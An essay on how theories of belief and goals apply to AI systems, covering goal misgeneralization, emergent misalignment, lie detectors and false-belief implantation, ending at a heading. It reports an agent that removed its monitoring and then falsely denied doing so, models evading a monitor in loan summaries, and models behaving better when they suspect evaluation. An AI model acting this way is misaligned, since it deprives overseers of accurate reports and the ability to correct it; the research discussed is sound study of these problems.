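Suppose the chatbot mistakes a harmful dose for a safe one and gives no warning. It has broken the first rule but not the second. Yet it can only try to follow the first rule by following the second. Fodor said that telling someone to act on the facts, whatever he believes them to be, is a little like advising him to "buy low, sell high". The advice describes success but doesn't help anyone achieve it. Fodor took this to support the formality condition. An externalist can answer that the pharmacy adopted the first rule because it cares about patients, and that the second would excuse the chatbot whenever it was wrong.

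Wide terms can also help to explain success. Suppose an agent has closed the right account 500 times in a row. One explanation is that it keeps track of which customer each manager means. Another company's agent may do equally well by a different method, perhaps by asking questions instead of searching old messages as the first does. A description of their internal states would have to treat them separately, while the wide explanation covers both. It also implies that if a manager had meant a different customer, the agent would have closed that customer's account instead.

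This is a good explanation that a bare list of the agent's commands would not provide, but it is consistent with the test for idle verdicts. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) argues that psychologists can use wide terms to describe what they want to explain and still explain it by states that they identify narrowly. The agent's success is a fact about customers and managers, but it happens because managers leave clues in their messages and the agent responds to them in a certain way. Two identical agents that receive the same messages are equally likely to send any given command, even if their histories make their words refer to different things. A developer who wants an agent to close the right account more often has to change what it receives or how it responds.

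## Predicting what a model will do in situations it has not met

An operator who has watched an agent close the right account 500 times will expect it to close the right one tomorrow. She doesn't need a theory about the agent's beliefs and goals to expect this, because tomorrow will resemble the days before. Then her company buys a competitor, and a third of the customers appear in the database twice. The agent has never handled duplicate records, so to predict what it will do, she has to guess what produced its earlier successes.

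Ascribing beliefs and goals to a system is meant to help us predict what it will do in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description lets us predict that the bear may stay awake in a warm winter, which we could not predict from a list of the dates on which it fell asleep.

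Developers cannot test a model in every situation it will meet, and some situations are too dangerous to set up, so they depend on predictions. But several sets of beliefs and goals can fit everything a model has done so far and lead to opposite predictions about what it will do when conditions change.

### Two medical AIs with the same record

Bellot and colleagues imagine an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Whether a patient recovers also depends on blood pressure, which is either level 0 or level 1. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1.

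In the example there are five equally common types of patient, who differ in ways that nobody records. Bellot and colleagues give equations for two internal models that the AI might have, and the equations imply the following:

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers at usual blood pressure (both models) | Recovers at level 1 (model 1) | Recovers at level 1 (model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
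| 1 | 1 | with B only | with B only | with B only |
| 2 | 0 | with B only | with neither | with A only |
| 3 | 0 | with A only | with B only | with A only |
| 4 | 1 | with either | with either | with either |
| 5 | 0 | with neither | with B only | with A only |
| **Success rate of A** | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Success rate of B** | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Under ordinary conditions, an AI with either model chooses B. When the second drug holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1, an AI with model 1 still chooses B, but one with model 2 switches to A. The models differ only in what they predict for types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure is usually 0. Nobody has seen how these patients respond at level 1, so we cannot tell from the AI's record which model it has.

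Sometimes an observer can rule out a choice anyway, and Bellot and colleagues' first theorem states exactly when. Suppose the observer wants to know whether the AI might choose A. For all the patients whose response at level 1 is unknown, she assumes the worst about B and the best about A. If B still comes out ahead, the AI will not choose A. When the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the condition is

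P(level 1 and recovery | B) > P(level 1 and recovery | A) + P(level 0 | A)

In the example the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so she cannot rule out A. If we swap the treatments, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so she cannot rule out B either. Better results for one treatment would not have helped, because only 40% of patients had level 1. The left side therefore could not exceed 0.4, and the right side could not fall below 0.6. Now suppose that 90% of patients had level 1, and that 70% of all patients both had level 1 and recovered with B, compared with 30% with A. Then the left side is 0.7 and the right side is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the observer can be sure that the AI will choose B.

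The converse is also true. Whenever the condition fails, there are two internal models that fit all the observations but imply different answers about whether the AI should prefer A, so no analysis of those observations could settle the question.

This result rests on assumptions that mostly make prediction easier for the observer. The AI's internal model correctly predicts what each treatment does under the original conditions, and the AI always picks the treatment with the highest expected value according to that model. The observer knows what the AI values, and the AI knows that the second drug fixes blood pressure at level 1. Under these assumptions, B's success rate in the example could be as much as 0.4 below A's. Weakening them makes predictions worse. If the AI's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 in total, B's success rate could be 0.55 below A's. If instead the AI pursues its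 own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded outcome is good, the observer can say only that the gap is at most 0.64. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, she cannot rule out anything.

We can learn more by watching the AI in other environments, such as a trial that sets patients' blood pressure directly, but this does not reveal all of its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues prove that we cannot tell from the AI's record whether it considers its own decisions fair, meaning that a patient would have done equally well had they belonged to another group.

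Bellot and colleagues call an AI "grounded" in an environment if its internal model gives the right probabilities for the results of each decision there. This differs from the referential grounding that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss. Both models in the table are grounded in Bellot and colleagues' sense. An AI with either model might have a state that refers to blood pressure, so the hospital could not predict which treatment to expect just from knowing that the AI had such a state.

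Two such AIs could even have learned from the same records and differ only because their weights started from different random numbers. The same causal chains would lead to both, and the same data would have selected their internal states. Functional role theory does distinguish them, because the state for blood pressure affects the choice of treatment differently in each. Researchers could look for this difference by changing that state in each AI and seeing which treatment it picks. In their post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should help us predict the results of such interventions. This may be hard, because Bellot and colleagues' internal models only summarize how an AI would choose, and a real network may not have a separate part for each line of the equations.

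### What the coin collector wanted

The observer in the medical example knew the AI's goal but was unsure of its beliefs. Goals can be just as uncertain, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a small network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded it only for getting the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

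The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. It can be worse than ordinary incompetence because the agent uses its abilities to pursue the wrong goal.

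Counting coins alone would have hidden the problem. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a comparison agent got it in 55.50%. The first figure by itself might suggest that the trained agent sometimes pursued the coin, but the small difference may only mean that it was better at staying alive. It ran into coins that were in its way and kept going.

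At least three goals fit the training runs equally well, and they lead to different predictions:

| If the goal is ... | When the coin is in the middle, the agent should | When the end wall lets it through, the agent should |
|---|---|---|
| to get the coin | go to the coin | go to the coin |
| to reach the end wall | run past the coin | stop at the wall |
| to move right | run past the coin | run through the wall |

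Langosco and colleagues also tested the case in the last column. The agent came to a passable wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "move right" predicts its behavior best.

Theories of content disagree about whether this was the agent's goal. A causal theory cannot easily pick one goal, because the coin, the wall and the right-hand end always occurred together in training. Teleosemantics has the same difficulty as it had with the frog. Millikan would ask what had to happen for the agent's behavior to succeed in training, and the answer is that it had to get the coin. But if we ask what the network was responding to, the answer is probably something about position. Interpretationists have no reason to prefer any of the three goals until they see the test runs, and then they should choose "move right".

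A teleosemanticist could say that the agent wanted the coin all along and was wrong about where it was. That is consistent with the test runs, but it doesn't help us predict what the agent will do, because we had to watch the agent to learn where it would go.

Functional role theorists would look for the state that controls the agent's movements. In principle they could find it before the test, but they might look in the wrong place. The network had an "actor" output, which chose the moves, and a "critic" output, which estimated how much reward was coming and helped to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Someone who treated those estimates as the agent's desires would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

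Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization in a way that makes Dennett's intentional stance mathematical. Let τ be a run of the agent and R a possible goal. The probability of the run, if some goal is guiding the agent, is

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

where the sum covers all the goals under consideration and η(R) is how likely each one was to begin with. They compare this with the probability of the run if the system is a mere "device" that follows a fixed pattern. In a simple grid world, an agent that headed for the place where its target used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. One that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of only 7%. By this standard, misgeneralizing agents do have goals, and their trainers are wrong about what those goals are.

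Knowing in advance which goal an agent will learn would be useful. Langosco and colleagues expect it to be one that is easier to learn than the intended goal or that offers more frequent success, just as people tend to care more about food than about how many descendants they have. But this doesn't narrow the possibilities much. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Although nothing in the reward favored color over shape, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

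More varied training is a better remedy than guessing. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had found coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere in the level. This works when trainers know which two things to separate, as they do in a video game.

### A model trained to write insecure code

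In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then wrote flawed code, which is all that anyone who knew only this history would have expected, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and said it was willing to harm people, in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions that the team had chosen in advance.

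Training on bad advice can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance tips. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model's first suggestion was to rob a bank. They note that "producing insecure code" and "being generally evil" are quite different concepts, and conclude that our descriptions of the training task leave out part of what the training changes inside the model.

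To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues broke the models' activations down into millions of features. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and it became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including bad ones. Training on bad answers would then strengthen the characters who give such answers, and those characters also behave badly in other situations.

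The feature gave an earlier warning of misalignment than the model's answers did. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but tests of the answers showed no misalignment until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Tests of behavior can miss much more than that. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when the researchers told the model to write each answer inside a short piece of Python code, which made the prompts resemble the insecure examples. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal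 recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip.

Additional training may make misalignment harder to see without removing it. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove almost all the misalignment from their model. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models could still be misaligned after training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples if a prompt contained cues related to code.

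Emergent misalignment is not inevitable. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. It also appeared late in training, and in five of the seven runs that produced it, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping earlier, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the task. But other training data can cause it in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

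### Whether the surprise was predictable

The persona explanation applies the intentional stance to a character. If we assume the model is now playing a villain, we can predict bad behavior far from the training task. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think this explanation is too simple. They recorded a model's activations on hundreds of ordinary prompts before the harmful training, and measured how close these were to its average activations on the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answer to it tended to be after training. Across 12 combinations of models and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before the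 harmful training could predict how misaligned a model's answers would be afterward.

Training history misled people when they described it in their own words, but the same history, combined with measurements of the original model, predicted much of the result. Li and colleagues calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so it does not show that single answers are predictable.

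They also compared the trained models with models prompted to be evil. In the prompted models, they found almost no relation on average between distance and harmfulness, which they take as evidence against the persona explanation. But the results varied widely between models, and in one of the four the prompt produced a correlation of −0.66, about the same as the harmful training did. A persona that depends on context, like the one that appeared on fishing trips, could also be stronger near the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, and scores can change substantially when a different judge rates the same answers.

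Li and colleagues found that the meaning of a question does not always predict how harmful a model's answer will be. They added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, which left its meaning much the same, but the harmfulness of the answers varied by an average of 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Distance from the training data did not predict these changes. A direction in the original model's activations, which the researchers had fitted to the trained model's answers to other prompts, predicted them moderately well, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

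### From ordinary behavior to catastrophe

People arguing about the risks of AI often use the intentional stance to predict behavior in situations very different from any they have observed. They ascribe a goal to a system because doing so predicts its ordinary behavior, then infer that the system would cause a catastrophe if that served the goal. A skeptic can accept that the ascription has worked in every case so far and still ask why it should work in a case involving human extinction, when none of the earlier cases did.

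Suppose we are considering two goals for an agent: finishing its tasks by permitted means (G₁) and finishing them by any means (G₂). In 1,000 tests, permitted means are always the quickest, and the agent always uses them. If E is this evidence, then

P(G₁ | E) / P(G₂ | E) = [P(E | G₁) / P(E | G₂)] × [P(G₁) / P(G₂)]

E is equally likely under both goals, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and the tests leave us just as unsure which goal the agent has. We would learn more from one test in which only a forbidden method works than from the other thousand.

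The skeptic is right that past success does not justify the forecast by itself. But people who expect an agent to stay harmless because it has been harmless so far are also extending a pattern to cases nobody has seen. Either forecast requires a reason to think that whatever produced the agent's past behavior will work the same way in the new conditions.

We usually have such a reason with people. We can predict that a neighbor will run from a burning house, even if we have never seen her near a fire, because we know how other people behave in fires and that she is like them in relevant ways. Language models learn from human writing, which gives us some reason to expect human patterns of behavior, but the model that wrote insecure code shows how quickly further training can change those patterns. Knowledge of how a system works is a better basis for prediction, and we have that knowledge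 for chess programs. For language models, the evidence would have to come from experiments on their internal states and from tests under many different conditions.

A test differs from real use in at least one respect, and the model may notice. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that someone was evaluating them. Removing that reasoning could increase covert actions. It is then hard to tell from tests whether a model behaves well in general or only when it seems to be tested, just as it is hard to tell whether an agent is seeking the coin or the end of the level when the coin is always at the end.

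### Categories that people may not share with models

The candidate goals discussed so far are easy for people to describe. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether models also use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They think labels such as "power seeking" and "self-preserving" may describe what a system does without identifying what causes it to do so. Coelho Mollo and Millière think unusual training might produce "alien" contents, which would be distinctions of this kind.

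Suppose an agent asks for administrator access in 50 tests, and its evaluators label the agent "power-seeking". Suppose also that the state behind these requests responds to a mixture of how many steps are left in the task and how often the server has refused a command. Both descriptions fit the 50 tests. But the evaluators will wrongly expect the agent to ask for more access even when its task is nearly done and nothing is blocking it. They may also miss trouble that the same state causes in situations unrelated to power.

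Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions among a network's internal states than finite descriptions can express. If we treat the states as infinite in number, there are uncountably many ways to divide them into two groups, while the descriptions can be listed one after another. We learn little about real models from this, as they recognize. Almost all of those distinctions are arbitrary, and the argument cannot show that a model uses any that we lack words for. Their examples of models using such distinctions are hypothetical.

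Wang and colleagues' results are some evidence on the other side, since the features that most strongly affected misalignment included recognizable ones for toxic characters and sarcasm. Pierucci and colleagues would reply that researchers mostly look for concepts they already have and value the results they can name. The recognizable labels are also approximate. Strengthening the "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts, while strengthening other features did reduce its accuracy. Someone who predicted its behavior from the ordinary meaning of "toxic" might have expected both effects or neither.

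Researchers can use a state to predict behavior without naming it. They can find out when it is active, change it, and measure what the model does differently. For example, the direction that Li and colleagues fitted helped predict which small changes to a question would produce harmful answers, although nobody had said what, if anything, the direction represented.

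## Telling a lie from an error

Operators often find out what an agent has done by asking it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had given a false answer. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent removed a monitoring integration while migrating a program, to match a reference implementation, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

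If the agent lied, its operator has reason to doubt its other reports, especially those about monitoring. If it lost track of its own changes, she can check its reports against a log and otherwise trust it about as much as before. Whether it lied seems to depend on what it believed, so a theory of content seems more likely to matter in practice here than anywhere else.

### What a lie requires

To lie is to say something one believes to be false in order to mislead someone. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, people also say false things in jokes, fiction and role play, or by mistake, and none of these are lies. People can also deceive without words, as when a football player deceives an opponent with a feint. But deception requires a goal, so someone who misleads a listener by accident has not deceived her.

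For the agent's denial to be a lie, its sentence must mean that it did not remove the monitor, it must believe that it did, and it must aim to mislead the user. Theories of content set different conditions for each:

| Theory | The sentence has this meaning if ... | The agent believes it removed the monitor if ... | It aims to mislead if ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional role | its words connect to other states and outputs much as ours do | a state left by the removal guides its other steps, such as which errors it looks for | a state representing the user's false belief as a goal helps cause the denial |
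| Causal chains | its words inherit their reference from people who used them | the theory says what a belief is about, not what makes a state a belief | the theory says what a goal is about, not what makes a state a goal |
| Selection | its words have the function of conveying this | training selected a state for tracking what the agent has done | training selected a state for producing false beliefs |
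| Interpretation | the best overall reading of its behavior gives them this meaning | its behavior makes most sense on that assumption | its behavior makes most sense on that assumption |

An agent can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose the raters who scored its reports during training preferred reports of clean, finished work but could not check whether they were true. Training would then have strengthened a habit of writing such reports partly because the false ones fooled the raters. A selection theorist could say that the habit has the function of misleading people. A functional role theorist who looked inside the agent might find no state that represents what the user thinks, and would then conclude that the agent was not trying to mislead anyone.

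### Definitions written for machines

AI researchers wanted a definition of deception that they could test. Francis Ward and colleagues proposed an influential one in 2023. Under their definition, an agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that it does not believe itself. They defined belief and intention by how an agent behaves and how it would behave in different circumstances.

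*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates their account with a game. A defender is either strong or, occasionally, weak, and can stand its ground or retreat. An attacker who cannot see which it is does best to attack only if the defender retreats. The defender therefore stands its ground even when it is weak. To find out whether it does so in order to prevent an attack, we ask what it would do if there were certain to be no attack. If it would then be content to retreat when weak, preventing the attack was its reason for bluffing. In general, if π is the agent's policy, π′ is an honest alternative and O is the outcome in question, the agent intends O when

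U(π) > U(π′), but U(π | O guaranteed) ≤ U(π′ | O guaranteed)

where U is how much the agent values the results. We could ask the same about OpenAI's agent: would it have told the truth if it had been certain that nobody would restore the monitor?

Some later definitions leave out the deceiver's beliefs and intentions. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that lead the receiver to act in the sender's favor. This is enough to measure how badly a system misleads people, but not to separate lies from errors. An agent that forgets its failures and reports success would count as deceptive if its users then approved its work. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure called belief misalignment, which matched people's judgments of deception more closely than four earlier measures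 did.

Other definitions still depend on what the deceiver believes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines a model as deceptive if it deliberately tries to create or maintain a belief that it considers false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with old attempts to teach apes language, advises researchers to be careful with the word "deception" unless they can show that the model privately kept an accurate representation of the facts.

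In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith and two colleagues at Google DeepMind borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. A dog that whines at the door, then plays in the garden, is harder to place on the scale. It may want its owner to think it needs to go out, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly skeptical, the second explanation becomes more likely.

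The same question arises with models. In one experiment, a model summarized loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to grant the loans. Training rewarded decisions that favored certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide something from the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely after such narrow training.

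### Looking for belief inside a model

If we could read a model's beliefs from its activations, we could compare them with what it says. But the early truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested in 2023 failed on negated statements. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the example of "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue", which activate similar neurons, so a probe can confuse lying with negation.

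Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards for calling an internal state a belief. The state should be accurate about things we would expect the model to know. It should be coherent, so that a model that accepts a statement rejects its negation. It should work uniformly across subjects, from geography to chemistry. And the model should use it in deciding what to say or do. The early probes failed the coherence standard. The use standard resembles the functional role theorist's condition and also excludes states that merely accompany true statements. Even a state that meets all four standards might not show what the model wants, which Chalmers's proposed thought log would record along with its beliefs.

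Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and check whether they succeeded. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a made-up news event, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. The team compared three methods: stating the claim in a persuasive prompt, editing particular weights, and training the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted.

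They used several tests to measure how deeply the model believed each claim. For the false claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to program a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. They told it that someone had just trained it on something false and asked what it really believed. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

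Prompted models used the false claims in related tasks but often gave them up under pressure. The edited models did poorly throughout. Models trained on the documents used the claims and usually defended them, sometimes trying to persuade their opponent, except when the claims were absurd. Making a trained model reason for longer barely changed its beliefs. The model's belief about gravity was inconsistent. It used an inverse cube law in physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

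Ordinary truth probes classified most of the claims that the team had implanted through prompts or documents as true, and the facts they contradicted as false. The team then searched a smaller model's activations for a direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. This stricter probe detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events set after the model's original training data ended and three of the five set before. Slocum and colleagues warn that a difference in activations does not prove that the model disbelieves the implanted claims. Their probe relied partly on how "normal" a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

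*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) tried to combine the methods. It trained a model on invented documents, with the false claim stated in the prompt each time, so that the model would learn to believe the claims in its prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the trained model still abandoned these beliefs when someone argued against them over several turns.

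These tests fit interpretationism well, since they measure whether ascribing a belief predicts what the model does in many situations. They also show why "does it believe this?" may have no simple answer. The model that used the wrong law of gravity and also criticized it had only some of the dispositions we would expect of a believer.

### Who decides which answers are lies

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples labeled as lies or honest answers. These labels depend on what the model believed, which the detector is supposed to measure. Researchers therefore have to adopt an account of belief before they can score the detector.

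One common rule comes from Liars' Bench, a collection of labeled transcripts that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses to train probes. Under this rule, a reply is a lie if researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question that it answers correctly in another conversation. The rule assumes that the model still believes the correct answer when it gives the wrong one.

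Smith and colleagues doubt that this is always so. They told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, this was no longer hard. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was sincere. In another test, Gemini had to play a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. It wrote its reply like a story, describing its own ramrod posture before assuring him that all the documents were safe. Models in such scenarios almost always returned to their usual identity when the researchers told them to stop role-playing.

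A wrong answer may also be an awkward way of following instructions. Researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question from a user who stated a harmful purpose, and required the model to reply with one letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to fool the user would have concealed.

Bad labels can make a good detector look bad and a bad one look good. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest answers that it clears:

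balanced accuracy = (share of lies caught + share of honest answers cleared) / 2

Suppose a test contains 100 answers labeled as lies, but the model believed 30 of them because of its prompt. A perfect lie detector would flag the other 70 and clear every answer labeled honest, so its balanced accuracy would be (0.7 + 1) / 2 = 0.85. A detector that only checked whether the prompt contained an instruction to deceive would score 1.

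Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the problem. Researchers can label a model deceptive when its written reasoning states a plan to deceive, but they would then mislabel deception as honest when the model doesn't write down its plan. They can train a belief into a model, but they then have to check that the training worked, as Slocum's team did. They can also study agents whose actions may contradict their words. This is often more informative than comparing two statements, but an agent's behavior outside controlled experiments also has more possible explanations.

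### Detectors in 2026

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute used two of these ideas to build a better test. They trained 13 "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately introduced flaw, and checked what they believed through their written reasoning. One model believed that every user was a woman. When a user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form of the verb. When a user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, then said it had no information.

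The team also tested whether these beliefs affected tasks unlike those in training. The team's organisms, made from two versions of Qwen, acted on their belief about gender in 60% and 78% of such cases, compared with 49% for an earlier organism from Liars' Bench. Models trained to do badly on mathematics questions in English reasoned about underperforming in 94% of new cases, even when a question disguised the mathematics in words.

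Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. One was another language model that read the reasoning and the answer. Two were probes, one of which used activations from the moment when a model answered the question "Did you lie?" The fourth used the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. When researchers had simply told models to lie, all four worked fairly well, and they did better on more capable models across a range of 31. On the trained organisms, the results were much worse:

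| Detector | Median balanced accuracy when prompted to lie | On trained organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the organisms, but it had an advantage because the team had discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Cooney and colleagues call this circular, because researchers can prove that a model secretly believes something only if they can already detect the belief in some setting. Their test therefore excludes lies that nobody can yet detect.

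Even the best probe in the table would be a poor basis for accusing an agent. Suppose it catches 65% of lies and clears 65% of honest reports, and 5% of an agent's reports are lies. When the probe flags a report, the probability that the report is a lie is

(0.05 × 0.65) / (0.05 × 0.65 + 0.95 × 0.35) ≈ 0.09

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., September 2026) investigated what such probes respond to. It used 8,916 answers from three models, some given as an ordinary assistant and others as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even if the statement agrees with the character's beliefs, on the grounds that a false answer can harm a user whatever the model's reason for giving it.

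They measured how often a probe ranks a true answer above a false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always gets the order wrong. Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from a character. But a probe could get such a score by recognizing the character's prompt. When they placed both kinds of answer after the same character's prompt, some probes fell below chance.

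Another test used answers that broke an instruction. Researchers asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to use square brackets. The right answer came in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". These are some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
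| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Almost every earlier probe seemed to confuse obedience with truth. The new probe did better because its training examples included true answers that disobeyed an instruction. When the team ran the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4, it passed this test and two similar ones almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with a character's prompt, so other confusions probably remain.

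The scores in the third column also depend on the definition of lying. If a model playing a flat-earther believes its answers while it plays that part, those answers are honest, and the true answers inserted into its replies are the ones it believes are false. Every label would then reverse. The "Did you lie?" probe would score 1 − 0.328 = 0.672, and the new probe would fall from 0.976 to 0.024. Cooney's team allows that role play may sometimes change a model's beliefs in this way, while von Klinski and colleagues label all such answers as lies. More data about the probes cannot settle which labels are right.

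### Four explanations of a false denial

There is more evidence about the agent that denied removing the monitor than about a chatbot playing a flat-earther, because the agent took an action and its denial contradicted that action. According to ABC News, the agent had also considered whether to keep the monitoring safeguards, and had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. So it had the relevant information at one point, though it may not have used that information when it wrote its report.

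OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had warned that models that work on a problem for a long time get more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Persistence explains the removal of the monitor better than it explains the denial, because removing the monitor helped the program match the reference. To explain the denial, we also have to assume that the agent tends to say whatever lets it finish.

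There are at least three other explanations. The agent may have made an error, perhaps because it lost track of one change among many. It may have been playing a role, writing the kind of report a careful engineer would write, in which every safeguard is still in place. Or it may have been hiding what it had done so that nobody would restore the monitor.

All four explanations fit the one denial. To separate them, researchers could return the agent to the moment before its report many times, change one thing, and count how often it tells the truth. Put simply, the explanations predict these reports:

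| Change | Error | Over-persistence | Role play | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rereads a record of its changes first | true | false | false | false |
| The user says the task is finished whatever the answer | false | true | false | false |
| The user asks it to drop any role and report plainly | false | false | true | false |
| It removed an ordinary part instead of a monitor, and admitting this would delay the task | false | false | false | true |

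Real results would be harder to interpret. An agent may both lose track of its work and prefer to finish, and asking it to report plainly might also make it check more carefully. An agent that was concealing something might recognize the test and answer truthfully. Still, OpenAI would learn much more from differences in the rates than from another denial of the same kind.

The explanations also lead us to expect different problems later. If the agent makes errors, it should sometimes report removing things it left in place, and its mistakes should become more common in longer tasks. If it is too persistent, it should also give false reports about failed tests and other unfinished work. If it is playing a careful engineer, its reports should be wrong wherever its work falls short of what such an engineer would do. If it is concealing the change it made, it should also mislead people in other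 ways that protect the change, for example when they ask why the alerts have stopped. A company could deal with errors by generating reports from a log, but to deal with concealment it would also have to protect the log.

### Did the agent mean its denial?

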